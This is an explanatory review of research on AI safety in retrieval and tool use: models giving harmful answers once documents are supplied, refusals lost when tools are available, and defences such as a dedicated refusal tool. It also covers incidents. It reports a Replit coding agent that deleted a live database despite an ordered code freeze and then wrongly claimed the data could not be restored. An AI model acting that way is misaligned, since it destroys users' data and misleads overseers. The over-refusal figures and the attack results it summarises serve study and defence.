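Restricting access to the document store protects only the copies inside it. The papers used in the open-book test came from PubMed, a public database, so a user could still paste the originals into a prompt, and a model with general web access might find them. For public information, the company would also need to restrict the model's other sources, so a restricted store works best for information that isn't public.

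Other proposals give trusted users the knowledge through the model itself. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could create the capable version by training the filtered model on the missing material, which would be fairly efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes another way to produce two versions, in which training confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights and the developer deletes that part before public release.

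*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the knowledge in a single model. The developer trains the model to use that knowledge only when a special marker appears at the start of the reply, and to refuse otherwise. The provider's software writes the marker, and a user who pastes it into a prompt gets a refusal. This would offer little protection if the weights were published, because whoever runs the model also controls the software that writes the marker.

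The proposals also differ in what a thief would gain. Someone who stole a filtered model without its document store would get little of the dangerous knowledge, but the fully capable version and the model with the marker both contain it. However, a public version made by filtering or deletion could presumably still answer from a supplied passage, as the filtered models did in the open-book test.

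A company with a restricted store would still have to decide which documents to leave in the ordinary one. Removing everything on the forbidden subject would stop the model from retrieving that knowledge from the ordinary store, but even harmless documents can make a model's answers less safe.

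## Safe models answering from safe documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found that many models answer harmful questions more often when they receive documents, even if the documents contain no harmful answers. A company that builds an assistant on its own documents may therefore get harmful answers from it, even after choosing a model that refuses harmful requests when it has no documents and checking every document before adding it to the store.

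### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

The team collected 5,592 questions that a chatbot should refuse, in 16 categories such as malware, fraud and political campaigning. The eleven models date from 2023 and 2024 and include small open models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Each model first answered the questions with an instruction to use only its own knowledge. It then answered them with an instruction to use only five passages from English Wikipedia. BM25, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, fetched these passages for each question. The two instructions were otherwise the same. A third instruction allowed both sources and gave nearly the same results as the second. Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers.

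When Llama-3-8B was given documents, its share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all 16. The share changed markedly for eight of the eleven models. The table shows the share of unsafe answers, with the last column calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All questions with documents |
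|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |
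| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |

### How much a cleaner document store would help

Wikipedia contains some material that can answer a harmful question, mostly in passages about well-known malware. The team called a set of five passages unsafe if at least one contained such an answer. Llama Guard 2 often flagged safe documents, so the team kept only the passages that Llama-3-70B also flagged, then checked those by hand. By this standard, 5.3% of the sets were unsafe.

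For Llama-3-8B, the two groups combine as follows:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

An unsafe set of documents made an unsafe answer about four times as likely, but unsafe sets were rare. Of the 5,592 questions, about 5,296 came with safe documents, and about 418 of those got unsafe answers. The other 296 or so came with unsafe documents, and about 93 of those got unsafe answers. So about 82% of the unsafe answers were to questions that came with safe documents.

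If the company deleted every unsafe passage, the search program would still return five passages per question, all of them safe. If the model then gave unsafe answers to the 296 questions at the same rate as to the others, it would answer 7.9% of all questions unsafely, or about 442 instead of 511, a reduction of only about 14%. Even if the model refused all 296 questions, 418 unsafe answers would remain, compared with about 17 when it had no documents.

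In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent, a language model that writes its own search queries, to answer factual questions. The agent was based on Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing unsafe documents from its search results reduced the rate of harmful answers from 32.4% to 31.7% on one set of harmful requests and from 36.3% to 35.2% on another.

Cleaning may help more with the opposite error, refusing harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested harmless questions with various mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions, but Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7%.

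### Possible reasons

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe documents and noticed two patterns. In some answers, the model used harmless facts for a harmful purpose, such as using a passage about climate change denial and how to counter it to write a misleading speech promoting denial. In others, the model added harmful information from its own weights, despite being told to use only the documents. The sample shows that both patterns occur, but not how much each contributes to the increase.

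An and colleagues tested part of the second explanation with 445 harmless questions. They gave each model five random passages, so a model that followed the instruction should have answered none of the questions correctly. Phi-3-Medium still got 28.8% right and Llama-2-70B 21.1%, evidently from their own knowledge. But Llama-3-8B got only 0.3% right and GPT-4o 2.9%, and both had become much less safe when given documents. A general tendency to ignore the instruction therefore can't explain why those two models became less safe. The researchers suggest that such models may use their own knowledge once they treat a question as safe to answer, but this test couldn't check that because it used only harmless questions.

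Their third explanation is that safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests made without documents. Summarising sources is a different task, and relevant documents may make a harmful question look legitimate. This is conjecture, since the team didn't examine the models' training or internal workings, but it fits the finding that even one document can noticeably change a model's behaviour. The team also found that adversarial prompts developed against a model without documents mostly failed once the model had documents. A safety test in one setting can therefore make a model seem either safer or less safe than it is in the other.

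### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma-7B

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate more than tripled with documents but remained close to 1%. Poor use of documents doesn't explain the low rate. When the retrieved passages contained the answer to a harmless question, the model answered correctly 77.8% of the time, the best result of the eleven models. A model can therefore be good at using documents and still refuse most harmful questions. Claude's safety training may have covered answering from documents, but the experiment can't show that.

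Gemma-7B looked safe partly because it was bad at answering questions from documents. It answered only 42.5% of the harmless questions correctly and refused 22.2%, often wrongly claiming that the passages lacked the answer. The other models answered at least 63.6% of them correctly and refused at most 4.7%. A version of Gemma that read documents better might also answer more harmful questions. Adding documents had little effect on Zephyr because it already answered many harmful questions without them.

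### Four kinds of document in newer models

In the Wikipedia experiment, a "safe" passage could be almost irrelevant to the question or nearly answer it. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled for this by choosing the documents themselves. They used a language model to help write 987 harmful questions based on Wikipedia articles, then tested models on 346 of them, chosen to cover types of harm more evenly. Each of these questions had a Wikipedia article that contained at least part of the answer. Models answered each question without documents, with that article, with other articles on the topic, and with random harmless articles.

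The five open models tested are mostly from 2024 and 2025, newer than most in the earlier study but older than today's leading models. The team avoided commercial models because sending them the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automated judges flagged it.

All five models gave harmful answers most often when they had the article containing the answer. With other articles on the topic, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often than without documents, and only Qwen-2.5 gave them clearly more often. In one case, Qwen-2.5 noted that the documents lacked the information but still gave a harmful procedure, much like the second pattern in the earlier study.

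The team also measured how often an answer contained the specific harmful information that the question asked for:

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Other articles on the topic | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
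| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Articles on the topic barely changed Qwen-2.5's score here, so most of its additional harmful answers apparently didn't contain the particular information requested.

Random articles led to the fewest harmful answers in every model, which suggests that a longer prompt isn't enough to make a model unsafe. But the models also had a reason to refuse that was unrelated to safety, because they were instructed to use only the documents, which were irrelevant. Refusals for lack of information did rise, and they could hide a weaker tendency to refuse for safety reasons. Repeating the test while allowing the models to use their own knowledge would help separate the two kinds of refusal.

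The finding about safe documents thus clearly holds for only one of these five models, but the type of question may explain some of the difference. The benchmark leaves out requests to write harmful content, such as the speech promoting climate change denial, so models have fewer chances to misuse harmless facts. Llama-3.1-8B did not become less safe when given safe documents on the topic, although the closely related Llama-3-8B became much less safe in the earlier study.

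Zhan and colleagues, who also gave Qwen-2.5-7B retrieved Wikipedia passages, provide some support for the Qwen-2.5 result. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 16.2% to 44.3% on one set of requests and from 14.3% to 51.0% on another. For the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the rate rose from 10.5% to 21.7% and from 8.8% to 17.3%. These figures are not broken down by whether the documents were safe.

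Phi-4 was the safest model both with and without documents, which fits An and colleagues' conclusion that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. But Qwen-2.5 ranked third of five without documents and last with relevant ones, so a developer choosing a model for retrieval needs to test it with documents.

### The choice of judge and retriever

The choice of judge can affect the size of the increase. In the Wikipedia experiment, Llama Guard 2 agreed with another automated judge on 85% of answers. Most refusals are easy to recognise as safe, but an informative answer about malware or police chases is harder to judge. Safe answers wrongly flagged as unsafe would therefore mostly inflate the rates with documents, and the 7.9% for Llama-3-8B may be too high.

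In Zhan and colleagues' test on 192 answers, Llama Guard 4 agreed with human ratings 78.1% of the time, GPT-OSS-20B 89.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 94.3%. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three judges, which each flagged between 14.1% and 19.6% of all answers. On cyberattacks, two of them flagged 24.0% and 22.2%, but the third, ShieldGemma, flagged only 4.2%. The differences between the four kinds of document were broadly similar with all three judges.

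Showing retrieved documents to an automated safety judge can also change its judgments. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, gave five judges the same harmful questions with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of the judgments of questions, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. It also changed 8.4% of the judgments of answers, and 64% of a hand-checked sample of those changes were from right to wrong. Harmless passages tended to push judgments of questions towards "safe". A company that filters answers from a retrieval system may therefore get more accurate judgments by showing the filter only the user's question and the answer.

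There is less evidence about retrievers. An et al. used only BM25, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser deliberately left the retriever out. She et al. also tried Contriever, which searches by meaning instead of shared words. Contriever generally changed fewer judgments, but the pattern was similar. However, this result applies to models that judge answers, not models that write them.

### Agents that search for themselves

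Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, turned five models into agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. They also tested versions of the four open models whose refusals someone had suppressed by editing the weights. The table shows how often each refused tasks from SafeArena, a set of harmful requests for web agents:

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia agent | Web agent | Refusals suppressed, no retrieval |
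|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 86% | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | Not tested |

Yu and colleagues report that agents with retrieval often behaved less safely than models whose refusals had been suppressed. This happened mainly on questions about social bias, where the scores are harder to interpret. For example, an agent asked whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries can score as biased for reporting statistics from a source.

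With Llama-3.2-3B, adding one document noticeably lowered refusals, and further documents made only a small difference. Better searching didn't restore the refusals, even when it raised the share of relevant documents found in a separate test from 16.8% to 49.7%. An agent with ColBERTv2, another retriever that searches by meaning, refused 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 65% for the Wikipedia agent. However, the two agents also ran on different software.

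Retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. On SafeArena, the refusal rate fell from 82% to 24% in the smallest Gemma 3, with one billion weights, and from 91% to 70% in the largest, with 27 billion. Instructions to consider safety before searching and answering had mixed effects. They returned Llama's refusal rate on SafeArena to its original 82% in one web agent, but on another test they lowered the rate of GPT-4o-mini's Wikipedia agent from 85% to 76%.

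Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may shift a model from judging a request to summarising information, or that instructions to search and answer may outweigh its safety training. Their experiments can't separate these explanations, because the agents received documents and new instructions together. Giving an agent the same instructions with a search tool that returns nothing would show how much the instructions contribute.

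### Safety training with a search tool

If safety training fails because it leaves out retrieval, including retrieval in the training should help. Zhan and colleagues trained a second version of their search agent, again starting from Qwen-2.5-7B, on a mixture of factual questions and harmful requests. The training rewarded correct answers to the questions, safe and helpful replies to the requests, and safe search queries, and it penalised unsafe queries. The second version gave harmful answers to 2.2% of one set of requests and 0.2% of another, compared with 32.4% and 36.3% for the version trained only on factual questions. The two versions answered factual questions about equally accurately.

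GPT-OSS-20B supplied the safety rewards and judged the results, so the agent may have learned to satisfy that judge. The improvement was still large with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, with rates of 7.2% and 5.9%, compared with 34.5% and 40.6% for the version trained only on factual questions. The safety-trained agent refused 12.1% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. The version trained only on factual questions refused 1.0%, and an agent built on Qwen-2.5-7B without either kind of training refused 5.4%.

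Part of the improvement may come from searching less. The safety-trained agent used its search tool for 21.8% of the first set of harmful requests and 4.9% of the second, compared with 72.8% and 68.6% for the version trained only on factual questions. It may therefore have learned to refuse before retrieving any documents, which would help less in a system that retrieves documents for every question. The experiments also didn't include a comparison model trained on the same harmful requests without a search tool, so it is unclear whether training with retrieval contributed to the improvement or any additional safety training would have worked as well.

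## Refusals learned in conversation and the tool calls of an agent

Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests mainly by judging the text the models write. An agent's reply can also contain tool calls, which the scaffold executes regardless of the surrounding text. Retrieval already makes many models refuse less often, and several studies from 2026 found a similar gap in refusals with tools that open patient records, transfer money or change a student's grade.

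### Requests refused in chat and carried out with tools

For *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three. Each set presents the same request as an ordinary chat message, with tools, and with tools and more insistent wording, such as a claim to special authority. Half the sets contain harmful requests and half harmless ones.

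Each of the four fields has five tools, and each tool has one forbidden use, which makes 20 forbidden actions. A short program detects them from the call itself, for example when a call requests protected health information or leaves a required approval field empty. The program flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of the runs with harmless requests, depending on the model, so false alarms can't explain most of the results. The team recorded the calls without executing them.

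Their main measure is conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat whose tool version led to an unsafe call / all requests refused in chat

Qwen3-14B, for instance, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 52%. The measure excludes requests that the model answered in chat, so a model can't score badly just because it seldom refuses.

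The table shows the results for the ordinary tool prompts. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls among requests answered in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
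| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

A refusal in chat has some predictive value, since every model made fewer unsafe calls for the requests it had refused, but for Qwen the difference is only about ten percentage points. Command R has the lowest divergence mostly because it rarely uses tools. It made a call for 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Llama's figures are less certain because it made unsafe calls for 28.9% of harmful prompts in this experiment but 45% to 61% in the team's later ones.

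A safety reminder in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, reduced the divergence in every model. The divergence fell from 63% to 39% for Qwen, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. The more insistent wording raised Qwen's overall divergence from 52% to 66% and had much less effect on the others.

### A weaker refusal signal

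Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models, using a method that Arditi and colleagues had developed for chat refusals. They recorded each model's internal values just before it began to reply, and averaged them separately for harmful and harmless chat prompts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction r. For a prompt with internal values x, the refusal signal is

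signal = x · r

A high value means that the model's internal state resembles its usual state for harmful chat prompts.

The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models and did not change significantly in the fifth, Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. In a random pair of prompts, one that led to an unsafe call and one that didn't, the first had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

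To test whether the weak signal causes the unsafe calls, the team set it to the value it has for the matching chat prompt and let the model continue. This prevented 24% of the unsafe calls in Qwen, 20% in Mistral, 34% in Command R, 13% in Llama and 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. In most cases where an unsafe call was prevented, the model made no call at all instead of a safer one, and 80% to 96% of the calls that remained were unsafe. The signal seems to influence whether a model uses a tool more than how the model uses it.

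Strengthening the signal further has the same drawback. In Qwen, it reduced unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also reduced tool use for harmless requests from 66% to 48%.

The direction may also be a poor measure of refusal in some models. When the team removed it, Command R, Mistral and Llama refused fewer harmful chat requests, as expected, but Qwen and Gemma refused more. Refusal may depend on several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) breaks refusal directions into smaller features, and Gupta and colleagues suggest other directions, layers or positions in the text could explain the calls they failed to prevent.

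### Separating tools from wording

The tool prompts in this benchmark name the tool to use, while the chat prompts never mention tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't attribute the gap to tool access alone. A model may also answer a request it previously refused just because the wording changed. The benchmark includes a reworded variant of each request, so the team could estimate this effect by counting how often a model refuses one chat variant and answers the other.

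Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, avoided much of this problem by keeping the request fixed. They used harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark, and left out those that hint at a particular tool. They then varied only the surrounding instructions and the available tools. The table shows how often each model refused:

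| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools available, told to answer in prose | Told to call the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
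| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference, but making the tools available lowered refusals in all eight models. This is the best evidence that tool access itself matters, because the instructions in that condition still asked for an answer in prose. The last column combines the effect of tool access with that of an explicit order to carry out the request, which could lower refusals even without tools.

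To identify refusals, the team used an AI judge in chat and checked for a call to the relevant function in the tool conditions. The rates are therefore not exactly comparable, and a harmful answer in prose could count as a refusal when tools were available.

The models still had internal information about harm when they were given tools. A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat also separated them fairly well with tools. But the models needed a stronger harm signal to refuse with tools than in chat. The difference in refusal rates was largest for the third of requests with the weakest signal, where rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools.

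This finding complicates the explanation by Gupta and colleagues. Rodríguez and colleagues also found a shift along the harm direction, but it was no larger than the shift along random directions, so a weaker refusal signal could partly reflect a general change in the model's activations when tools are present. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) adds a possible reason for the higher threshold. It finds that the scaffold gives a model a tendency to call tools, which the content of a request can suppress.

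In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) also gave models identical prompts with and without tools. They simulated a bank that limits each transfer to $1,000 and forbids customers from splitting larger payments. In one example, a model refused in chat to transfer $2,000, but with a transfer tool it made two payments of $1,000. Depending on the kind of request, Llama-3.1-70B broke the rules, or tried to, in 12% to 85% of its runs with tools, and Mistral-7B in 0% to 76%.

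The results with tools differ from the text-only results partly because a model without tools can't transfer money. A fairer comparison is with how often the models gave advice that broke the rules in the text-only runs. Llama never did, so its increase with tools is striking. Mistral did in up to 18% of runs, and when the request described an emergency, it broke the rules 18% of the time both with and without tools.

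### Larger commercial models

The models discussed so far all have open weights, and most are small. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six larger models, including the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on forbidden requests in six regulated fields. In five of the seven scenarios for each field, the prompt also used a known technique for getting past refusals.

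With ordinary instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21% to 33%. A safety reminder raised Claude's rate to 95% and GPT-5.2's from 31% to 73%. But Claude's lead came largely from using no tools, which it did in 74% of runs with ordinary instructions. In runs where they used tools, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. These rates are low partly because, in four of the six fields, the test's data tools returned every record regardless of the query, so any call to one counted as forbidden.

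Cartagena and Teixeira also wrote each request in two forms, one that names the tools and one that only describes the goal. Naming the tools made no significant difference for five of the models, but GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls about ten percentage points less often when the prompt named the tools. This suggests that tool names account for only a small part of the gap in the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, though the two studies used different models.

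Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models that accept pictures as well as text. Each harmful request came with a picture, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and the question "How can I do this?" The models could zoom in, read text in the picture, label its contents or run code on it. All 11 failed to refuse more often with these tools than without them:

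| Model | Failed to refuse without tools | Failed to refuse with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

Zooming in on a photograph is harmless, so the harm in this study comes from the answer. The increases are also much smaller than those Rodríguez and colleagues found, perhaps because of the stronger models, the milder tools or the different measure of harm.

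Takehi and colleagues tested five commercial models with two prompt styles, each with and without tools, to separate the effect of tools from that of wording. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 percentage points with a short prompt and 4.2 with a detailed one, whereas changing the style alone changed it by at most 0.5 points. The tools' output seemed to matter little. When the team replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool.

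The original request may lose prominence as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and picture just before the final answer made refusals more common in every model, though only modestly. Failures to refuse were also more common after more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that refuses at once has no reason to call tools.

### A refusal and a call in the same run

A model can refuse in words and make the forbidden call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 such cases among roughly 4,500 runs with a safety reminder, or about one in 20. When instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 79% of its written refusals came with a forbidden call.

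Cartagena and Teixeira judged the text by the final reply, after all the tool calls had finished, so a model that declined to share the records may already have looked them up. Withholding the contents is better than revealing them, but looking them up still breaks a rule against opening the records.

An example published by Gupta and colleagues shows another way this can happen. Someone asked Gemma for a privileged legal file. The model refused but offered to demonstrate how it would use the search tool, adding that it would not execute the call. The log still contains a call for that file, and a scaffold that executes every correctly formatted call would have fetched the file.

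Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, looked for written refusals in the same turn as a tool call, before the model could see the result. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, 296 harmful requests and the address of a relevant web page for each. Of the calls the models made to fetch these pages, 33.6% came with a written refusal. The share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

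Fetching a page is less serious than transferring money, and an agent could reasonably read a page before deciding to refuse. But on average across the seven models, 74.5% of the calls led to a harmful answer. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of requests, so a test that counted only unsafe calls would have rated it the safest of the seven, but it gave harmful answers from its own knowledge in 64.5% of the remaining cases.

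Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models produce text and choose tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training mainly affects the text. Nawal and colleagues tested whether text training can carry over. They fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none of which involved tools. In three models, calls for harmful requests fell sharply while calls for harmless ones remained common:

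| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% |

These results are evidence that refusals in conversation and decisions about tool calls don't come from two completely separate processes. But the same training also made Llama-3.2-3B less likely to call the tool for harmless requests, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling it for such requests altogether. Qwen2.5-7B began to produce repeated fragments of tool calls. The team trained each model only once, so the success in three models is preliminary.

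### MOSAIC: refusal as a tool call

A written refusal does not stop the scaffold from executing a call. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) address this by giving the model a separate tool for refusing. In their system, MOSAIC, the model first writes a plan and can then write a safety check, covering points such as possible harm and whether the action can be undone. It then calls an ordinary tool, gives a final answer or calls the refusal tool with a reason. Calling the refusal tool ends the run, so the model can't carry on after refusing, though it may already have acted in earlier steps.

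Microsoft Research couldn't retrain GPT-4o and GPT-5, so it added only the MOSAIC instructions and the refusal tool. The table includes results for injected instructions, which are hostile commands placed in the user's prompt or a tool's output.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with MOSAIC | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 0% | 92% | 0% | 91% |
| Average harm score | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
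| Harmless tasks refused | 0% | 19% | 0% | 24% |
| Followed instructions injected into the prompt | 76% | 21% | 42% | 26% |
| Followed instructions injected into tool output | 67% | 27% | 3% | 2% |

The jump in refusals makes the improvement look larger than it was, especially for GPT-5. The original versions had no refusal tool, but GPT-5's low harm score shows that it carried out little of the harmful tasks even without one. The harm score, a better measure of the improvement, fell by 77% for GPT-4o and by about 45% for GPT-5.

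The 19% and 24% refusal rates are for harmless tasks from AgentHarm, which pairs each harmful task with a similar harmless one, so they are unusually easy to mistake for harmful requests. Refusing that many harmless tasks would be a serious drawback in everyday use, but on more ordinary tasks from another benchmark, completion rose slightly, from 89% to 93% for GPT-4o and from 98% to 99% for GPT-5.

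Agarwal and colleagues also trained four open models to use MOSAIC. For each training task, the model makes four attempts, and another language model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie, so its score lies between 0 and 3. The full reward is

reward = comparison score + format score − length penalty

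The format score rewards replies that the scaffold can parse, and the penalty discourages long ones. If each attempt were only labelled appropriate or inappropriate, all four could get the same label, and the model could not learn from the differences between them. Comparing the attempts in pairs avoids this problem.

The training cut Qwen2.5-7B's harm score from 0.18 to 0.09 and raised its refusals of harmful tasks from 74% to 87%. Six repeat runs produced harm scores between 0.03 and 0.15, so the size of the gain is uncertain. After training, Phi-4 refused 19% of harmless tasks, down from 43%, but its refusals of harmful tasks also fell, from 94% to 88%.

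The tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5 can't show how much of the improvement came from the refusal tool, because the team added it and the new instructions together. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 59% of harmful tasks when trained with the tool but without the separate safety check, compared with 87% when trained with both, which suggests that the tool alone isn't enough. The check is still text that the model writes, and Agarwal and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee a matching action. MOSAIC therefore depends on the model's decision to refuse, unlike a permission check outside the model.

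## Incidents where an instruction or label forbade what permissions allowed

Two commercial products have done things that a rule forbade but their permissions allowed. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database although its user had told it to change nothing. In early 2026, Microsoft's office assistant returned text from confidential emails that customers' policies should have kept from it.

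### The deleted database at Replit

Replit is a service where people describe an app in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, had been using it for about nine days when the agent deleted his app's database. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to ask permission before acting.

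The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. Replit used the same database for development, where the agent builds and tests the app, and production, the live version that serves users. Lemkin hadn't expected this. The agent had direct access to the database, and its credentials allowed it to delete live data.

Lemkin seems to have discovered the loss when he returned to the project. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he promised "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission after "panicking" when database queries returned nothing.

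Much of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". According to Runtime, a technology newsletter, he also acknowledged that Replit had no way to separate the development and production databases.

| Statement | Made by | Other evidence |
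|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin and the agent | Masad confirmed it |
| Development and production shared a database | Lemkin | Masad acknowledged it |
| Lemkin had ordered a code freeze | Lemkin and the agent | Masad responded to the complaint without confirming the details |
| The agent "panicked" | The agent | None beyond its own text |
| Nobody could recover the data | The agent | False, because Lemkin recovered them |

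The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model asked about an earlier action writes a plausible answer, which may not match the process that led to the action. The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier state, couldn't help, but he tried the rollback and it worked. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could explain the error without an attempt to deceive.

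Lemkin said he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it is also unclear what the warnings were about. SaaStr connects them to the code freeze, while The Register reports them next to a different complaint, that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, according to NDTV. Within days, Replit released a test version of separate development and production databases. It also improved the rollback system, gave the agent access to the documentation and began work on a planning mode, in which users can talk to the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a code freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze on such a service. He also reported that the agent had broken another freeze seconds after he posted this.

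### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat can answer questions about a person's emails and files. A company can set a policy that excludes anything labelled "Confidential" from Copilot. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how this should work. The writer sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content.

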